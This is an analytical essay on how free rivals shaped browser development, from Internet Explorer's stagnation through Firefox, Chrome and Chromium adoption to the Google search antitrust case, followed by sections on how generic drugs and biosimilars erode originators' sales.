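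On January 22, 1998, Netscape made its browser free and promised to publish the source code of the next version. *Anyone remember this?* (Baker, 2008) reprints the announcement, in which Netscape said it hoped to use the work of thousands of outside programmers and sell more of its other products. Critics thought Netscape should have dropped the price sooner. Linda Lawrence, a Netscape vice-president, told the Mail & Guardian that the company had needed browser sales to pay for research. Its free rival was now taking away that revenue.

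Netscape's losses reflect Microsoft's limits on its distribution as well as Internet Explorer's free price. According to findings published by the US Department of Justice (2006), Microsoft's executives thought a good free browser would not win enough users by itself, so they set out to restrict Netscape's distribution. Microsoft required computer makers to include Internet Explorer and pressed them to leave out Netscape's Navigator. It also paid internet providers to distribute only its browser. AOL, the largest provider, wanted a place on the Windows desktop instead of money, and Microsoft agreed even though this hurt its own online service, MSN.

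AOL agreed to buy Netscape for $4.2 billion in November 1998. By then the browser's developers had decided to abandon much of the old code and rewrite it. They never released version 5, and Netscape 6, which came out in November 2000, was slow and unfinished. In *Internet Explorer 7.0* (Joel on Software, 2003), the programmer Joel Spolsky blamed such rewrites for Internet Explorer having so little serious competition. AOL was still paying for the work, so lack of money probably wasn't the main cause of the delay.

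### Six versions in six years, then none for five

| Version | Released | Months since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 1995 | – |
| 2 | November 1995 | 3 |
| 3 | August 1996 | 9 |
| 4 | September 1997 | 13 |
| 5 | March 1999 | 18 |
| 6 | August 2001 | 29 |
| 7 | October 2006 | 62 |
| 8 | March 2009 | 29 |
| 9 | March 2011 | 24 |
| 10 | October 2012 | 19 |
| 11 | October 2013 | 12 |

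The gaps between Internet Explorer releases were already growing before the long pause, although an interim version, 5.5, came out in July 2000. Netscape was weakening during those years, but Internet Explorer was also becoming larger and harder to change. Release dates were a poor guide to Microsoft's investment in Windows, but they are more useful here because several people who worked on Internet Explorer have described what happened to the team.

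### Where the programmers went

Dean Hachamovitch, who led the team that made version 7, explained what had happened after version 6 in a Microsoft blog post, *What have you guys been doing since IE6?*. Many of the programmers who had built the browser's underlying technology went to work on new foundations for Windows applications, including Avalon, a system for drawing text, windows and graphics. Others moved to the Windows desktop, MSN or instant messaging, and some left for Office or the Xbox. Many of those still working on the browser fixed security flaws or made special changes for large customers. Hachamovitch wrote that this work had not been enough.

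Microsoft disbanded the Internet Explorer team shortly after version 6, according to Lindberg in *Dean Hachamovitch*, an interview from about the time of version 7. An unnamed Microsoft executive had told the writer Charles Ferguson much the same in 2004, in a passage that Willison (2004) excerpts: "Microsoft effectively disbanded the Internet Explorer group after killing Netscape."

The usual explanation is that Microsoft had won and had no reason to spend more. Redmond magazine's *The Schwartz Report* (2013) gives this account and calls Microsoft complacent. The journalist Paul Thurrott disagrees. He says Microsoft moved the browser team to Longhorn, the long-delayed project that became Windows Vista, to build features that would combine the web with Windows. The career of at least one team member, Chris Wilson, fits Thurrott's account. In *IE and Standards*, Wilson recalls working on every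 major version from 2 to 6, then on Avalon, part of Longhorn, before returning to the browser.

Thurrott explains where the programmers went, and he is probably right that nobody was being lazy. But the move still depended on Microsoft having no strong rival, which is the usual explanation for why Internet Explorer stopped improving. In 1996, taking hundreds of people off the browser would have driven users to Netscape. After 2001, it did Microsoft almost no harm for a while. Lindberg puts Internet Explorer's share at about 96% in 2002, the year after work on it had largely stopped.

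This was "redirect", one of the four responses to a free rival, except that no rival had prompted it. Microsoft's total research spending rose between fiscal 2002 and 2004, so its accounts did not show that work on the browser had shrunk.

In *How Microsoft Lost the API War* (Joel on Software, 2004), Spolsky argued that Microsoft deliberately stopped improving the browser because better web applications would make Windows less necessary. If so, Microsoft would have held the browser back even with programmers to spare. Bresnahan and colleagues found a similar conflict in the company's internal documents. The browser's developers wanted it to run on every computer, including Macs and PCs with old versions of Windows, while the Windows group wanted people to buy the new version. Senior managers sided with the browser's developers while Netscape was a threat. Once they expected to win, they closed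 the separate browser division and gave the browser to the Windows group.

However, that decision came soon after version 3, and Microsoft went on to release versions 4, 5 and 6, so control by the Windows group did not stop development by itself. It may have mattered later, once Netscape was no longer a threat, because nobody running the browser then had a strong reason to improve it at the expense of Windows.

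Antitrust pressure is a weaker explanation. *Lessons from the Microsoft Case* (Schmalensee, 2002) dates the lawsuit to May 1998 and the ruling against Microsoft to April 2000. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 5 and 6 during the case, and work on the browser slowed at about the time the company settled with the Justice Department in November 2001. The case may have made executives wary of adding features to Windows, but neither Hachamovitch nor Ferguson's source mentioned it.

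### The security crisis and Firefox

At first, attacks on users did more than rival browsers to get Microsoft's attention. In June 2004, criminals used flaws in Microsoft's web server and browser to install password-stealing software on the computers of people who visited ordinary websites. US-CERT, the US government's computer security team, listed switching to another browser as one way to reduce the risk. In a public online chat with the Internet Explorer team that July, someone asked why anyone should keep using the browser after that advice (*IE Team chat transcripts*, 2004).

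Microsoft's main response was Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, a large security update released in August 2004 that also added a pop-up blocker to Internet Explorer. Hachamovitch told Lindberg that customers had asked for better security in 2003, and that after the update they wanted more than security. Microsoft had already started rebuilding the browser team before the update came out, and Slashdot carried news of it in June.

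The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation released Firefox 1.0 on November 9, 2004. It had taken over the project that Netscape began when it published its code. Firefox had tabs, a built-in search box and better support for web standards, the shared rules for how a page should look and behave. Test versions had been available for more than a year, and Spolsky had switched to one in 2003 because he thought it had caught up with Internet Explorer.

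On the day Firefox 1.0 launched, Gary Schare of Microsoft said there were "no plans right now" for a separate new version of Internet Explorer before Longhorn, the next version of Windows, according to eWeek's *Microsoft to Update IE Before Longhorn?* (2004). Fourteen weeks later, on February 15, 2005, Bill Gates announced Internet Explorer 7 for Windows XP.

Microsoft didn't credit Firefox. In Microsoft's *IE7*, Hachamovitch explained that customers wanted more security, sooner, and on XP. Gytis Barzdukas, a director in Microsoft's security business, told Naraine (2005), in *IE 7.0 Leaves Windows 2000 Users Out in the Cold*, that the company couldn't worry too much about Firefox. But two months before the announcement, Ferguson's unnamed source had said that Microsoft was rebuilding the team because Firefox was gaining share and because a better browser would help Microsoft compete in search.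 An anonymous executive had less reason than an official spokesman to play down a competitor, though this is only one person's account.

Security problems and competition from Firefox are hard to separate as causes of Internet Explorer's renewed development. The security problems gave people a reason to leave Internet Explorer, and Firefox was a good replacement. Without a usable alternative, few people would have followed the advice to switch browsers, and Microsoft could have kept issuing security fixes without adding tabs or improving support for web standards.

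Microsoft would have released a new browser eventually without the pressure. At the July 2004 chat, its staff said they had some plans for Internet Explorer in Longhorn, the version of Windows later named Vista. Version 7 for XP came out in October 2006, only about three months before consumers could buy Vista, so the pressure probably brought the new browser forward by only months. Its larger effect was to give the new version to the hundreds of millions of people who already had XP and might not have bought Vista for years.

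Version 7 mostly added features that rival browsers already had. It introduced tabs, a filter for fraudulent websites and a reader for news feeds, but it still didn't fully support CSS2, a 1998 standard for page layout. Microsoft released version 7 six days before Firefox 2.0 came out. This time the team stayed together, and Taft (2006), in *Microsoft*, reported that it was already working on version 8.

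Firefox kept growing anyway. The research firm Net Applications put its share of web use at about 4% at the end of 2004, 10% in 2005, 14% in 2006, 17% in 2007, 21% in 2008 and 25% in 2009. Internet Explorer was down to about 62% in November 2009, according to Marshall's *Why everybody should be grateful for five years of Firefox*.

### Chrome and the contest over speed

Google released a test version of its browser, Chrome, on September 2, 2008, and published most of the code as an open-source project called Chromium. Google's email, maps and documents ran inside browsers and depended on JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Most browsers then ran JavaScript through an interpreter, which carries out a program's instructions one at a time. Chrome's engine, V8, first translated the program into the processor's own instructions, which ran much faster.

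The contest over JavaScript speed had begun before Chrome appeared. In June 2008 the developers of WebKit, the open-source engine behind Apple's Safari, announced a new JavaScript interpreter that was 1.6 times as fast as their old one on a test called SunSpider. Mozilla announced a faster engine, TraceMonkey, that August. Chrome intensified the competition when it appeared in September. Later that month the developer Charles Ying ran SunSpider on all three engines and measured about 0.9 seconds for WebKit's latest, 1.3 for Chrome's and 1.5 for TraceMonkey. A year later Google reported that Chrome's JavaScript performance had improved by more than 150% since the first test version.

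Internet Explorer 8, released in March 2009, was far behind rival browsers. That November, Steven Sinofsky, who ran Windows, showed an early version of Internet Explorer 9. Redmond Channel Partner (2009) reported that it came much closer than version 8 to Firefox, Opera and Chrome on SunSpider, a JavaScript speed test. On Acid3, a web standards test marked out of 100, version 8 scored 20 and the early version 9 scored 32, while Firefox 3.5 scored 93 and Safari 4 scored 100.

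Version 9, released in March 2011, ran SunSpider more than ten times as fast as version 8, roughly level with Chrome, and scored 95 on Acid3. It also used the graphics chip to draw whole pages, which most browsers did not yet do by default. Version 7 had done little more than match its free rival, as theory predicts for a product whose price can't rise with quality, but version 9 went somewhat further. Microsoft could not know how good its browser would have to be by the time it was finished, because several rivals were improving every few months.

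### Open source or Google's money?

Open-source developers ended the pause with very little money. The Mozilla Foundation started in 2003 with a promise of $2 million from AOL, which was closing its Netscape browser team. Its revenue in 2004 was about $6 million, while Microsoft had once spent over $100 million a year on Internet Explorer. Mozilla's costs were low partly because Netscape and AOL had already paid programmers to work on the code for years. The code was open, so others could keep developing it after those companies lost interest.

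Firefox sent searches to Google, which paid Mozilla a share of the resulting advertising income. Mozilla's revenue rose to about $53 million in 2005 and $67 million in 2006, and Google supplied about 85% of the 2006 total. This money helps explain how Mozilla could hire enough engineers to keep competing with Internet Explorer. Most of it arrived after Firefox 1.0, so it can't explain why that version was good enough to worry Microsoft. By the time of the speed contest, Google was paying for Chrome and for most of Mozilla's work.

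Google released Chrome to protect its search business, as it did with Android. In 2006 it had complained to US regulators that Internet Explorer 7's search box favored Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft could not change the search engine in Chrome, and Google did not have to pay another browser maker for searches made there. Two advertising-funded search companies were now giving away browsers, and much of the renewed spending came from rivalry between large companies that competed partly through open-source code.

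Internet Explorer was free both when it stagnated without a capable rival and when Microsoft renewed its spending after one appeared. Microsoft did not publish its browser budget after 2001, so the evidence for that spending is the rebuilt team and the shorter gaps between versions. Microsoft could afford to respond because revenue from Windows and Office funded the work, whereas Netscape had relied on browser sales to fund its research.

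The spending did not win back Microsoft's users. Internet Explorer's share had fallen below 50% by 2010, and Chrome overtook it in 2012, according to Thurrott. Microsoft eventually built its browser on Chromium, the code Google had given away.

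## What happened to rival browser engines once Chromium was free to use?

A browser engine turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. It reads the text and layout instructions, works out where everything goes, draws the result and runs the page's JavaScript. An engine is much harder to write than tabs, bookmarks and the address bar. It also has to handle badly written pages, keep up with new web standards and resist attacks from hostile sites, so it needs a large permanent team.

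Google gives away Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome. Aaron Gustafson of Microsoft said in *Smashing Podcast Episode 8 With Stephanie Stimac And Aaron Gustafson* (2020) that Chromium includes the engine, the user interface and the tools for building the finished program. A company can change the appearance, connect its own accounts and ship a browser. According to *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* (Sreekanta, 2025), hundreds of projects use the code, including Bloomberg's financial terminals and the controls of SpaceX capsules.

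| Engine | Developer | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Presto | Opera | Opera began replacing it in 2013 |
| Trident, later EdgeHTML | Microsoft | Microsoft announced its replacement in 2018 |
| WebKit | Apple | Still in Safari |
| Blink | Google | Split from WebKit in 2013, now part of Chromium |
| Gecko | Mozilla | Still in Firefox |

### Opera and Microsoft give up their engines

Opera, a Norwegian company, announced in February 2013 that its new products would use Chromium, which then relied on WebKit. In *300 Million Users and Move to WebKit*, Opera promised users mainly that more websites would work properly. The iPhone and Android browsers both used WebKit, and many developers of mobile sites tested only in those browsers, so pages could break in Opera's own engine, Presto, even if it followed every web standard.

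Opera said it would move its engineers to other work rather than simply save their salaries. Its spokesman Bruce Lawson said in IBTimes UK's *Opera Web Browser Hits 300m Users, Moves to WebKit* that Opera could "focus on innovation" instead of duplicating what WebKit already did. Some of the engineers improved the shared engine. Lawson said in List Apart's *Bruce Lawson on Opera's Move to WebKit* that on the day of the announcement, Opera submitted a small change to how WebKit arranged text in columns, which Opera's own engine, Presto, had handled better. When Google split Blink from WebKit two months later, Opera followed Google. Several of Opera's engine developers, including Philip Jägenstedt, eventually joined Google. Opera never published the cost of Presto, so outsiders can't check how much of that money went into new features instead.

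Microsoft had far more money than Opera but made the same decision. On December 6, 2018, it announced that its Edge browser would adopt Chromium (Microsoft, 2018). Microsoft's *Tip of the Day* cited better compatibility for customers and less fragmentation for web developers. Edge had only about 4% of desktop users, so developers had little reason to test their sites in it. Joshua Bakita, a former intern on the Edge team, complained that Google kept changing its sites in ways that broke other browsers, and gave the example of a hidden element on YouTube that slowed down video in Edge. Google denied doing this deliberately, but Microsoft's engineers had to respond to such changes either way.

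The free code let both companies stop this work, but it was only part of the reason they did. If Google had kept Chromium closed, websites would still have favored Chrome, and Microsoft would have had to keep trying to catch up or find another engine.

Microsoft promised to become a significant contributor to Chromium. According to *Rebuilt Chromium-based Microsoft Edge will work on Mac*, its early plans covered touchscreens, accessibility and computers with ARM processors, the kind also used in phones. Microsoft (2018) also offered code that connects Chromium to UI Automation, the Windows system that screen readers use. By the time the new Edge came out in January 2020, Microsoft had contributed more than 1,900 changes.

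Microsoft ended some engine work completely. In 2021 it stopped fixing security flaws in ChakraCore, the open-source version of its old JavaScript engine. It still maintains Internet Explorer's engine inside Edge for companies whose internal websites depend on it, and has promised to do so until at least 2029. Microsoft has not said how many people worked on its own engine before it switched to Chromium, or how many work on Chromium now. Whatever the numbers, Edge users probably got a better browser, because they now receive Google's improvements too.

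### Who does the work on Chromium?

Google made over 100,000 commits (recorded code changes) to Chromium in 2024, about 94% of the total, according to Sreekanta, a Google employee. That leaves roughly 6,400 for Microsoft, Opera and everyone else combined. A commit can be a typo fix or months of work, so the percentage does not measure cost or importance, but the gap is so wide that Google must be doing most of the work.

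Sreekanta put the cost of maintenance alone at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This pays for running thousands of test servers, handling hundreds of bug reports a day and keeping old code in order. Google was asking other companies for money when it published Sreekanta's figures, so it had a reason to stress how much it spent.

The request came with a new fund, Supporters of Chromium-Based Browsers, which the Linux Foundation launched on January 9, 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). Meta, Microsoft and Opera were the first members, but none announced how much it would give. The fund therefore shows that other companies are willing to help, but not that they have taken over much of the cost.

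The fund also doesn't change who controls Chromium. According to the Linux Foundation's *Supporters of Chromium-Based Browsers*, only the fund belongs to the foundation, and the Chromium projects keep their existing governance. New web features need approval from three members of a small group that includes people from Microsoft and other companies, but Google employs most of the engineers and owns the Chromium trademark.

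A company that changes its own copy of Chromium has to pay to maintain the changes. For example, Google replaced the system that browser extensions use with one that limits what ad blockers can do. Other Chromium browsers could keep the old system only by maintaining its code themselves, and that work grows with each new version of Chromium. Free code saves a company most of the cost of an engine only if the company accepts most of Google's decisions.

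### Why Apple's and Mozilla's engines survived

Apple requires browsers on the iPhone to use its engine, WebKit, so Chrome and Firefox for the iPhone have put their own interfaces on top of it. This protects WebKit from the compatibility problem that ended Presto, because developers who want iPhone users must make their sites work in WebKit. Apple says the rule helps it keep the iPhone secure. But because iPhone users cannot switch engines by switching browsers, Apple has less reason to improve WebKit.

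European law forced Apple to allow other browser engines on the iPhone in the EU from March 2024. More than a year later, no major browser maker had released one there. Mozilla and others objected that Apple's conditions would require them to maintain separate apps for Europe and the rest of the world.

Mozilla has no phone or operating system to protect Gecko, and Firefox's share of web use had fallen below 3% by 2025. Mozilla's revenue still comes mainly from royalties paid by search companies. In 2014, royalties made up $323 million of its $330 million in revenue, and it spent $213 million on software development, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014*. Royalties were $528 million in 2021 and $510 million in 2022, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors' Report, and Consolidated Financial Statements*.

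In 2023 Mozilla had revenue of about $653 million, including $495 million in royalties, and spent about $260 million on software, roughly 5% less than in 2014 after adjusting for inflation. The software total also covers products other than Firefox, so spending on Gecko, Firefox's engine, may have fallen further. In 2020 Mozilla cut about 250 jobs and disbanded the team behind Servo, an experimental engine that divided page layout among several processor cores. Parts of Servo were already in Firefox, and volunteers and other companies have since continued the project.

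Google was still the main payer in 2025, when Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's finance chief, testified that it supplied about 85% of Firefox's revenue.

In late 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine in the United States, and Yahoo reportedly agreed to pay $375 million a year. Many users switched back to Google, and Mozilla did the same in 2017. Another company can therefore fund an independent browser engine, but it has to value the searches highly and persuade people to keep using its search engine.

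### The US search case

In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default in browsers and on phones. The government asked the court to make Google sell Chrome and to ban nearly all such payments, which came to more than $26 billion in 2021. Mehta refused both requests in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

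Chrome depends on Google's servers, security systems and engineers, and Mehta doubted that a new owner could replace them without making the browser worse. He had the same concern about Chromium. He accepted that a payment ban could open the search market to competitors, but thought the risk to companies that rely on the money was too great. Muhlheim had testified that losing the money could start a "downward spiral" and put Firefox out of business. Opera said it would find it hard to keep investing. Apple's Eddy Cue said Apple would develop fewer new products and features.

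These witnesses work for companies that receive the payments, so they had an interest in the result. But the government's own economic expert agreed that payments might fall at first, because Google's competitors would not have to bid as much. She expected consumers to gain in the long run but could not say how long that would take. A small browser maker could run out of money before then.

Mehta did ban exclusive contracts. He also barred Google from making payments conditional on a partner keeping its search engine or browser in place for more than a year. That should help other search companies bid, but it makes Mozilla's income harder to predict, and browser engine projects often take several years.

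The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), though by late May Google had not yet had to share the search data that Mehta also ordered it to give competitors. Google has appealed the monopoly ruling. Mulholland's *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026) gives the company's view that people use Google because they want to.

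The government has also appealed because it still wants the payment ban. The states that joined the case argue that without a ban, Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google 'threaten Firefox'* (2026) reported in August that Mozilla had responded that a ban might force it out of the browser market. That month, the advocacy group Public Knowledge asked the appeals court to order a sale of Chrome after all (MediaPost, *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues*, 2026).

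The D.C. Circuit had not set an argument date in the Google search appeal when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21. Both sides had asked for a date as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The payments that support Firefox therefore remain legal for now.

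### AI browsers on a shared engine

In 2025 several companies used Chromium to build browsers with AI assistants that could summarize pages, compare products or fill in forms. These included Comet, which the AI search company Perplexity launched in July, and ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October, as well as The Browser Company's Dia and Opera's Neon, which cost about $20 a month. Google added its own assistant, Gemini, to Chrome, and in January 2026 began letting some subscribers give it whole tasks, such as booking travel.

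These companies were competing on what they built on top of the engine. An AI company that had to write an engine first would have needed years before it could test whether anyone wanted its assistant. Ben Goodger, who had helped create Firefox and then Chrome, led engineering for Atlas, OpenAI's browser. He could work on what the browser does for its user because Google was already paying other people to work on the engine.

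The new browsers depend on Google, a direct competitor that also sells AI models. Perplexity tried to change that in August 2025 by offering $34.5 billion for Chrome. It promised to keep Chromium open and invest $3 billion in Chrome and Chromium over two years. Many people doubted that Perplexity could raise the money, and three weeks later Mehta declined to order a sale, so Google had no obligation to consider the offer.

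### Did total spending on engines fall?

Total spending on browser engines can fall sharply without much loss of new work. In a hypothetical example, two companies each spend $100 million a year on their engines, with $80 million going to support the same web standards and $20 million to their own ideas. Together they spend $200 million, but $80 million of that duplicates work. If one company then adopts the other's engine and contributes $10 million of improvements, total spending falls by 45%, to $110 million, while spending on distinct work falls by only about 8%, from $120 million to $110 million.

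Opera's and Microsoft's decisions to adopt Chromium probably had similar effects. Both companies stopped paying to rebuild features that Chromium already had, and both contributed something to the shared engine. Google's spending is so large that total investment may have risen since 2013. I think duplicated work is more likely to have fallen than total engine development.

Some duplication was useful, though. Separate engines competed on JavaScript speed in 2008, and Servo tried a design that an established engine could not easily have adopted all at once. Google chose to duplicate work when it split Blink from WebKit, because its engineers found that sharing an engine with Apple slowed them down. Fewer engines mean fewer independent attempts at the same problem, even if the combined budget stays the same.

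A firm answer would require annual engine budgets or staff numbers from Google, Apple, Microsoft and Opera, starting several years before each change. Mozilla would also have to report its figures for Gecko separately from those for its other software. None of this is public. Commit counts cannot replace these figures because they omit the abandoned engines and do not show what each change cost.

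## How do generics enter a drug market, and what do they take?

A drug company usually knows years ahead roughly when generic copies of its drug will arrive, because the date depends mostly on the law. Until then it sells the drug without competition from copies, often for more than a decade. None of the software companies had such a period of protected income, and AI developers don't have one either. Sun and Netscape also could not know when a free rival would become good enough to take their customers.

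The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 set most of the rules for chemical drugs in the United States, the largest drug market. It made drugs much cheaper to copy and, in return, gave longer protection to originators, the companies that first develop and sell a drug.

### Patents, exclusivity and proof of equivalence

A US patent lasts 20 years from the application. Drug companies usually apply before they test a drug in people, so much of that time passes before they can sell it. The Hatch-Waxman Act lets an originator recover up to five years on one patent, but the extended patent can't last more than 14 years after approval. For example, if a company applies for a patent in 2000 and the drug reaches the market in 2012, the patent has eight years left, or 13 with a full extension.

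A new chemical drug also gets five years of data exclusivity, during which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will not accept an application for a generic. If the application challenges a patent, the FDA will accept it after four years. The exclusivity protects the originator even if its patents are weak.

A generic must contain the same active ingredient as the original. To show that the two act alike in the body, the generic maker typically gives both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood, and how fast. The FDA generally wants the ratio between the two versions' measurements, including the margin of error, to fall between 80% and 125%. The generic maker doesn't have to repeat the large trials on patients because it can rely on the original maker's clinical data, as Fish & Richardson's *Hatch-Waxman 101* explains.

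### A reward for attacking patents

Originators often hold several patents on one drug, covering the ingredient, the tablet and particular uses, and some expire years after others. A generic maker can challenge them before they expire by declaring that a patent is invalid or that its product doesn't infringe it. According to the FDA's *Patent Certifications and Suitability Petitions*, if the originator sues within 45 days of hearing about the challenge, the agency generally has to delay approval for 30 months, unless the patent expires or the generic maker wins in court sooner. The first company to challenge generally gets 180 days with the only approved generic, though companies that file on the same day share this right. The originator may also sell its own unbranded version during that time.

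A hypothetical example shows why six months can be worth a lawsuit. If a drug sells $1 billion a year and the first generic takes 60% of the units at 61% of the old price, its maker earns about $180 million in six months. If seven generic makers later share 85% of the units equally at 5% of the old price, each earns about $3 million over six months. A company might therefore spend $10 million on a lawsuit that it has only a one in ten chance of winning.

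Generic makers now routinely challenge brand-name drugs' patents. Grabowski, Long and colleagues (2021) found in *Continuing trends in U.S. brand-name and generic drug competition* that 93% of drugs with sales above $250 million had faced at least one challenge, on average six years after launch, before generics arrived. An earlier study, summarized in the review *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines*, found that for big-selling drugs, generic makers won 45% of challenges to patents on the active ingredient and 97% of challenges to patents on the formulation. Many other cases ended in settlements, in which the companies usually agree on a date for the generic to enter the market.

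Even so, originators get a long period without copies. Among drugs that first faced generics in 2017–2019, Grabowski and colleagues found an average of 14.1 years between launch and the first generic, or 13.0 years for the bigger sellers. These averages had changed little in a decade. They leave out drugs that never attracted a generic. GaBI Online's *US brand-name drug market exclusivity periods remain relatively unchanged* (2021) notes that the researchers declared conflicts of interest, including employment at the consulting firm Analysis Group.

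The date when a drug's key legal protection ends only approximates when generics arrive. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* found that generics of four major drugs arrived 7 to 13 months after that date. But an error of a year is small compared with 14 years of sales.

### How much prices and sales fall

Prices depend heavily on how many generic makers enter. In 2019 the FDA compared the prices of generics launched in 2015–2017 with the brand's price before generics entered. FDAnews' *FDA Flags Link Between Generic Competition and Lower Drug Prices* gives the study's figure for a single generic. ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the research office of the US health department, followed Medicare prices for three years after the first generic entered. The table shows how far generic prices were below the brand's old price.

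| Generic sellers | Prices manufacturers received (FDA) | Prices Medicare drug plans paid (ASPE) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | – |
| 2 | 54% | – |
| 3 | – | about 20% |
| 4 | 79% | – |
| 6 or more | over 95% | – |
| 10 or more | – | 70–80% |

Medicare's prices include what wholesalers and pharmacies add, which probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Many drugs never attract enough sellers for the largest price drops. In ASPE's data, 60% of drugs had fewer than 5,000 Medicare users a month, and those drugs had about three generic sellers on average. Prices also keep falling for years. One study that ASPE reviews found that prices fell 32% in the first year and 82% after eight years.

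How far prices fall after generics enter varies widely by drug. *Estimating Cost Savings from New Generic Drug Approvals in 2023* (Tavasoli Hozouri, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) tracked the average price across brand and generic versions for a year after new generic approvals. A tablet of Latuda, a psychiatric drug, fell from $43 to $0.80. Vyvanse, for attention disorders, fell only from $12 to $9 a capsule, although the FDA had approved 13 generic applications. The cancer drug Revlimid fell only from $891 to $800, because its original maker had settled patent cases by letting generic makers sell limited quantities until early 2026.

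The originator loses customers even faster than prices fall. According to Grabowski and colleagues, the brand kept an average of 23% of units a year after generics arrived, and 18% for bigger-selling drugs. If the brand's price stays the same, it loses about four fifths of its revenue within that year. Some originators hold their price or even raise it, and sell to the few patients who insist on the brand.

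The Association for Accessible Medicines, the generic makers' trade group, reports in its *2026 U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report* (2026) that generics made up 89% of US prescriptions filled in 2025 but only 11.6% of prescription drug spending. Most of the spending goes to drugs without generic versions.

### Why a cheaper drug can lose patients

A drug can lose patients to its competitors even as generic entry makes it cheaper. *The Unexpected Consequences of Generic Entry* (Castanheira, Ornaghi and Siotis, 2019) examined 95 molecules that lost protection in the United States between 1994 and 2003, counting brand and generic versions together. The average price fell by about 45%, but the molecule's share of doses sold in its treatment area fell by 31% in pharmacies and 26% in hospitals.

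They attribute this to a fall in promotion. Originators pay sales representatives to visit doctors and leave free samples. Once generics are available, persuading a doctor to prescribe the molecule mostly benefits whichever company makes the generic that the pharmacy stocks, so nobody has much reason to pay for promotion. Originators had already halved their promotion by the time generics arrived, and eventually cut it by 85 to 89%, while makers of rival drugs still under patent kept promoting theirs.

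Castanheira and colleagues model generic entry with two patented drugs, A and B. Let μ be the number of patients, δ their sensitivity to price, and e how much patients differ in which drug suits them. If the drugs are equally good, each company charges e/δ and promotes its drug at level μ/(2δ). A's price then reduces its appeal by e, while its promotion adds μ/(2δ). Generics of A bring both its price and its promotion to zero, so A becomes less appealing overall if the promotion had added more than the price took away, which is the case when μ > 2δe.

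If e and δ are both 1 and μ is 2.4, for example, B's share rises from 50% to 62.5% when A becomes generic, and B can raise its price by 25%. If μ is instead 1.6, B's share falls to about 42%. Firms promote more in a large market, and close substitutes already keep prices low, so in those markets generic entry eliminates a lot of promotion but lowers the price less.

The sales data broadly support this. A generic version of one drug raised a patented rival's share by an estimated 15% or so when the rival was a top seller in pharmacies and all the drugs in that market worked the same way. The gain was smaller in hospitals, for less popular drugs and in markets with several types of treatment, and it roughly disappeared where all three applied. The prices of patented rivals didn't change measurably, though the data omit some discounts.

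Some originators switch patients to one of their newer patented drugs before the old one loses protection, as AstraZeneca did with the stomach drugs Losec and Nexium. These switches made the effect stronger, but the researchers still found it when they separated out those cases. Their data are old, however, and insurers now push harder for generics. Other studies they cite disagree about whether total use of a molecule rises, falls or stays the same after its patent expires.

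A low price was therefore not always enough to win customers from different products. Android and Chrome were free too, but Google spent heavily to distribute them because it earned money from their users. A generic molecule rarely has a sponsor with a similar incentive to distribute it.

### Entresto's ten years and what followed

Novartis launched the heart drug Entresto in 2015. Its annual reports give these worldwide sales, in billions of dollars:

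| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

The FDA approved a generic from MSN Pharmaceuticals in July 2024, but patent protection kept it off the market for another year. In July 2025 a US judge refused to block it any longer, according to Invezz's *Novartis shares fall as profit lags estimates* (2025), and generics went on sale.

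By then Novartis had sold about $33 billion of Entresto, more than half of it in the last two and a half years. The extra year was especially valuable to Novartis because a drug's sales often take years to peak, which can make the final years of protection worth far more than the early ones.

Quarterly sales of Entresto fell from $2.36 billion before generics arrived to $1.88 billion in the quarter when they did, according to Fierce Pharma's *Newer drugs came to Novartis' aid as 2 top-selling blockbusters stalled*. In the first quarter of 2026, sales were $1.3 billion, down 46% from a year earlier, according to pharmaphorum's *Novartis shares fall as Entresto sales weaken*. These totals include Europe, where Entresto still had patent protection, so they understate the effect of generics in the United States. But a lower price negotiated by Medicare took effect in January 2026, so generics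 may not explain the whole drop.

Novartis as a whole lost much less. Its total sales fell 5% in the first quarter of 2026, but in the third quarter they were up 4% from a year earlier, at $14.5 billion, according to Watson's *Novartis ist im dritten Quartal zurück auf Wachstumskurs* (2026). Newer protected drugs had made up for the losses.

### Copies of biologic drugs

Biologics are large molecules made in living cells, and a competitor can't reproduce one exactly. It makes a biosimilar instead, and must show that any differences don't matter to patients. A separate law, passed in 2010, stops the FDA from approving a biosimilar until 12 years after it approved the original.

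Common estimates put the cost of developing a biosimilar at $100 million to $300 million, compared with a few million for a simple generic. Higher costs mean fewer competitors and usually smaller discounts. Early biosimilars often launch at list prices 15 to 35% below the original. In October 2025 the FDA proposed dropping one of the most expensive trials for many biosimilars.

A big discount doesn't guarantee sales. The Association for Accessible Medicines' *2024 U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report* (2025) found that biosimilar copies of Humira, a best-selling arthritis drug, together won less than 2% of its market in 2023, although some cost over 80% less. The companies that manage US drug plans collect rebates from the makers of original drugs, which can make the expensive original more attractive to them. But Humira's copies gained ground after CVS Caremark, one of the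 largest of these companies, dropped Humira from its main lists of covered drugs in 2024. Biosimilars of filgrastim, which helps cancer patients avoid infections, have reached 87% of that drug's market, according to Senate testimony by Long (2026).

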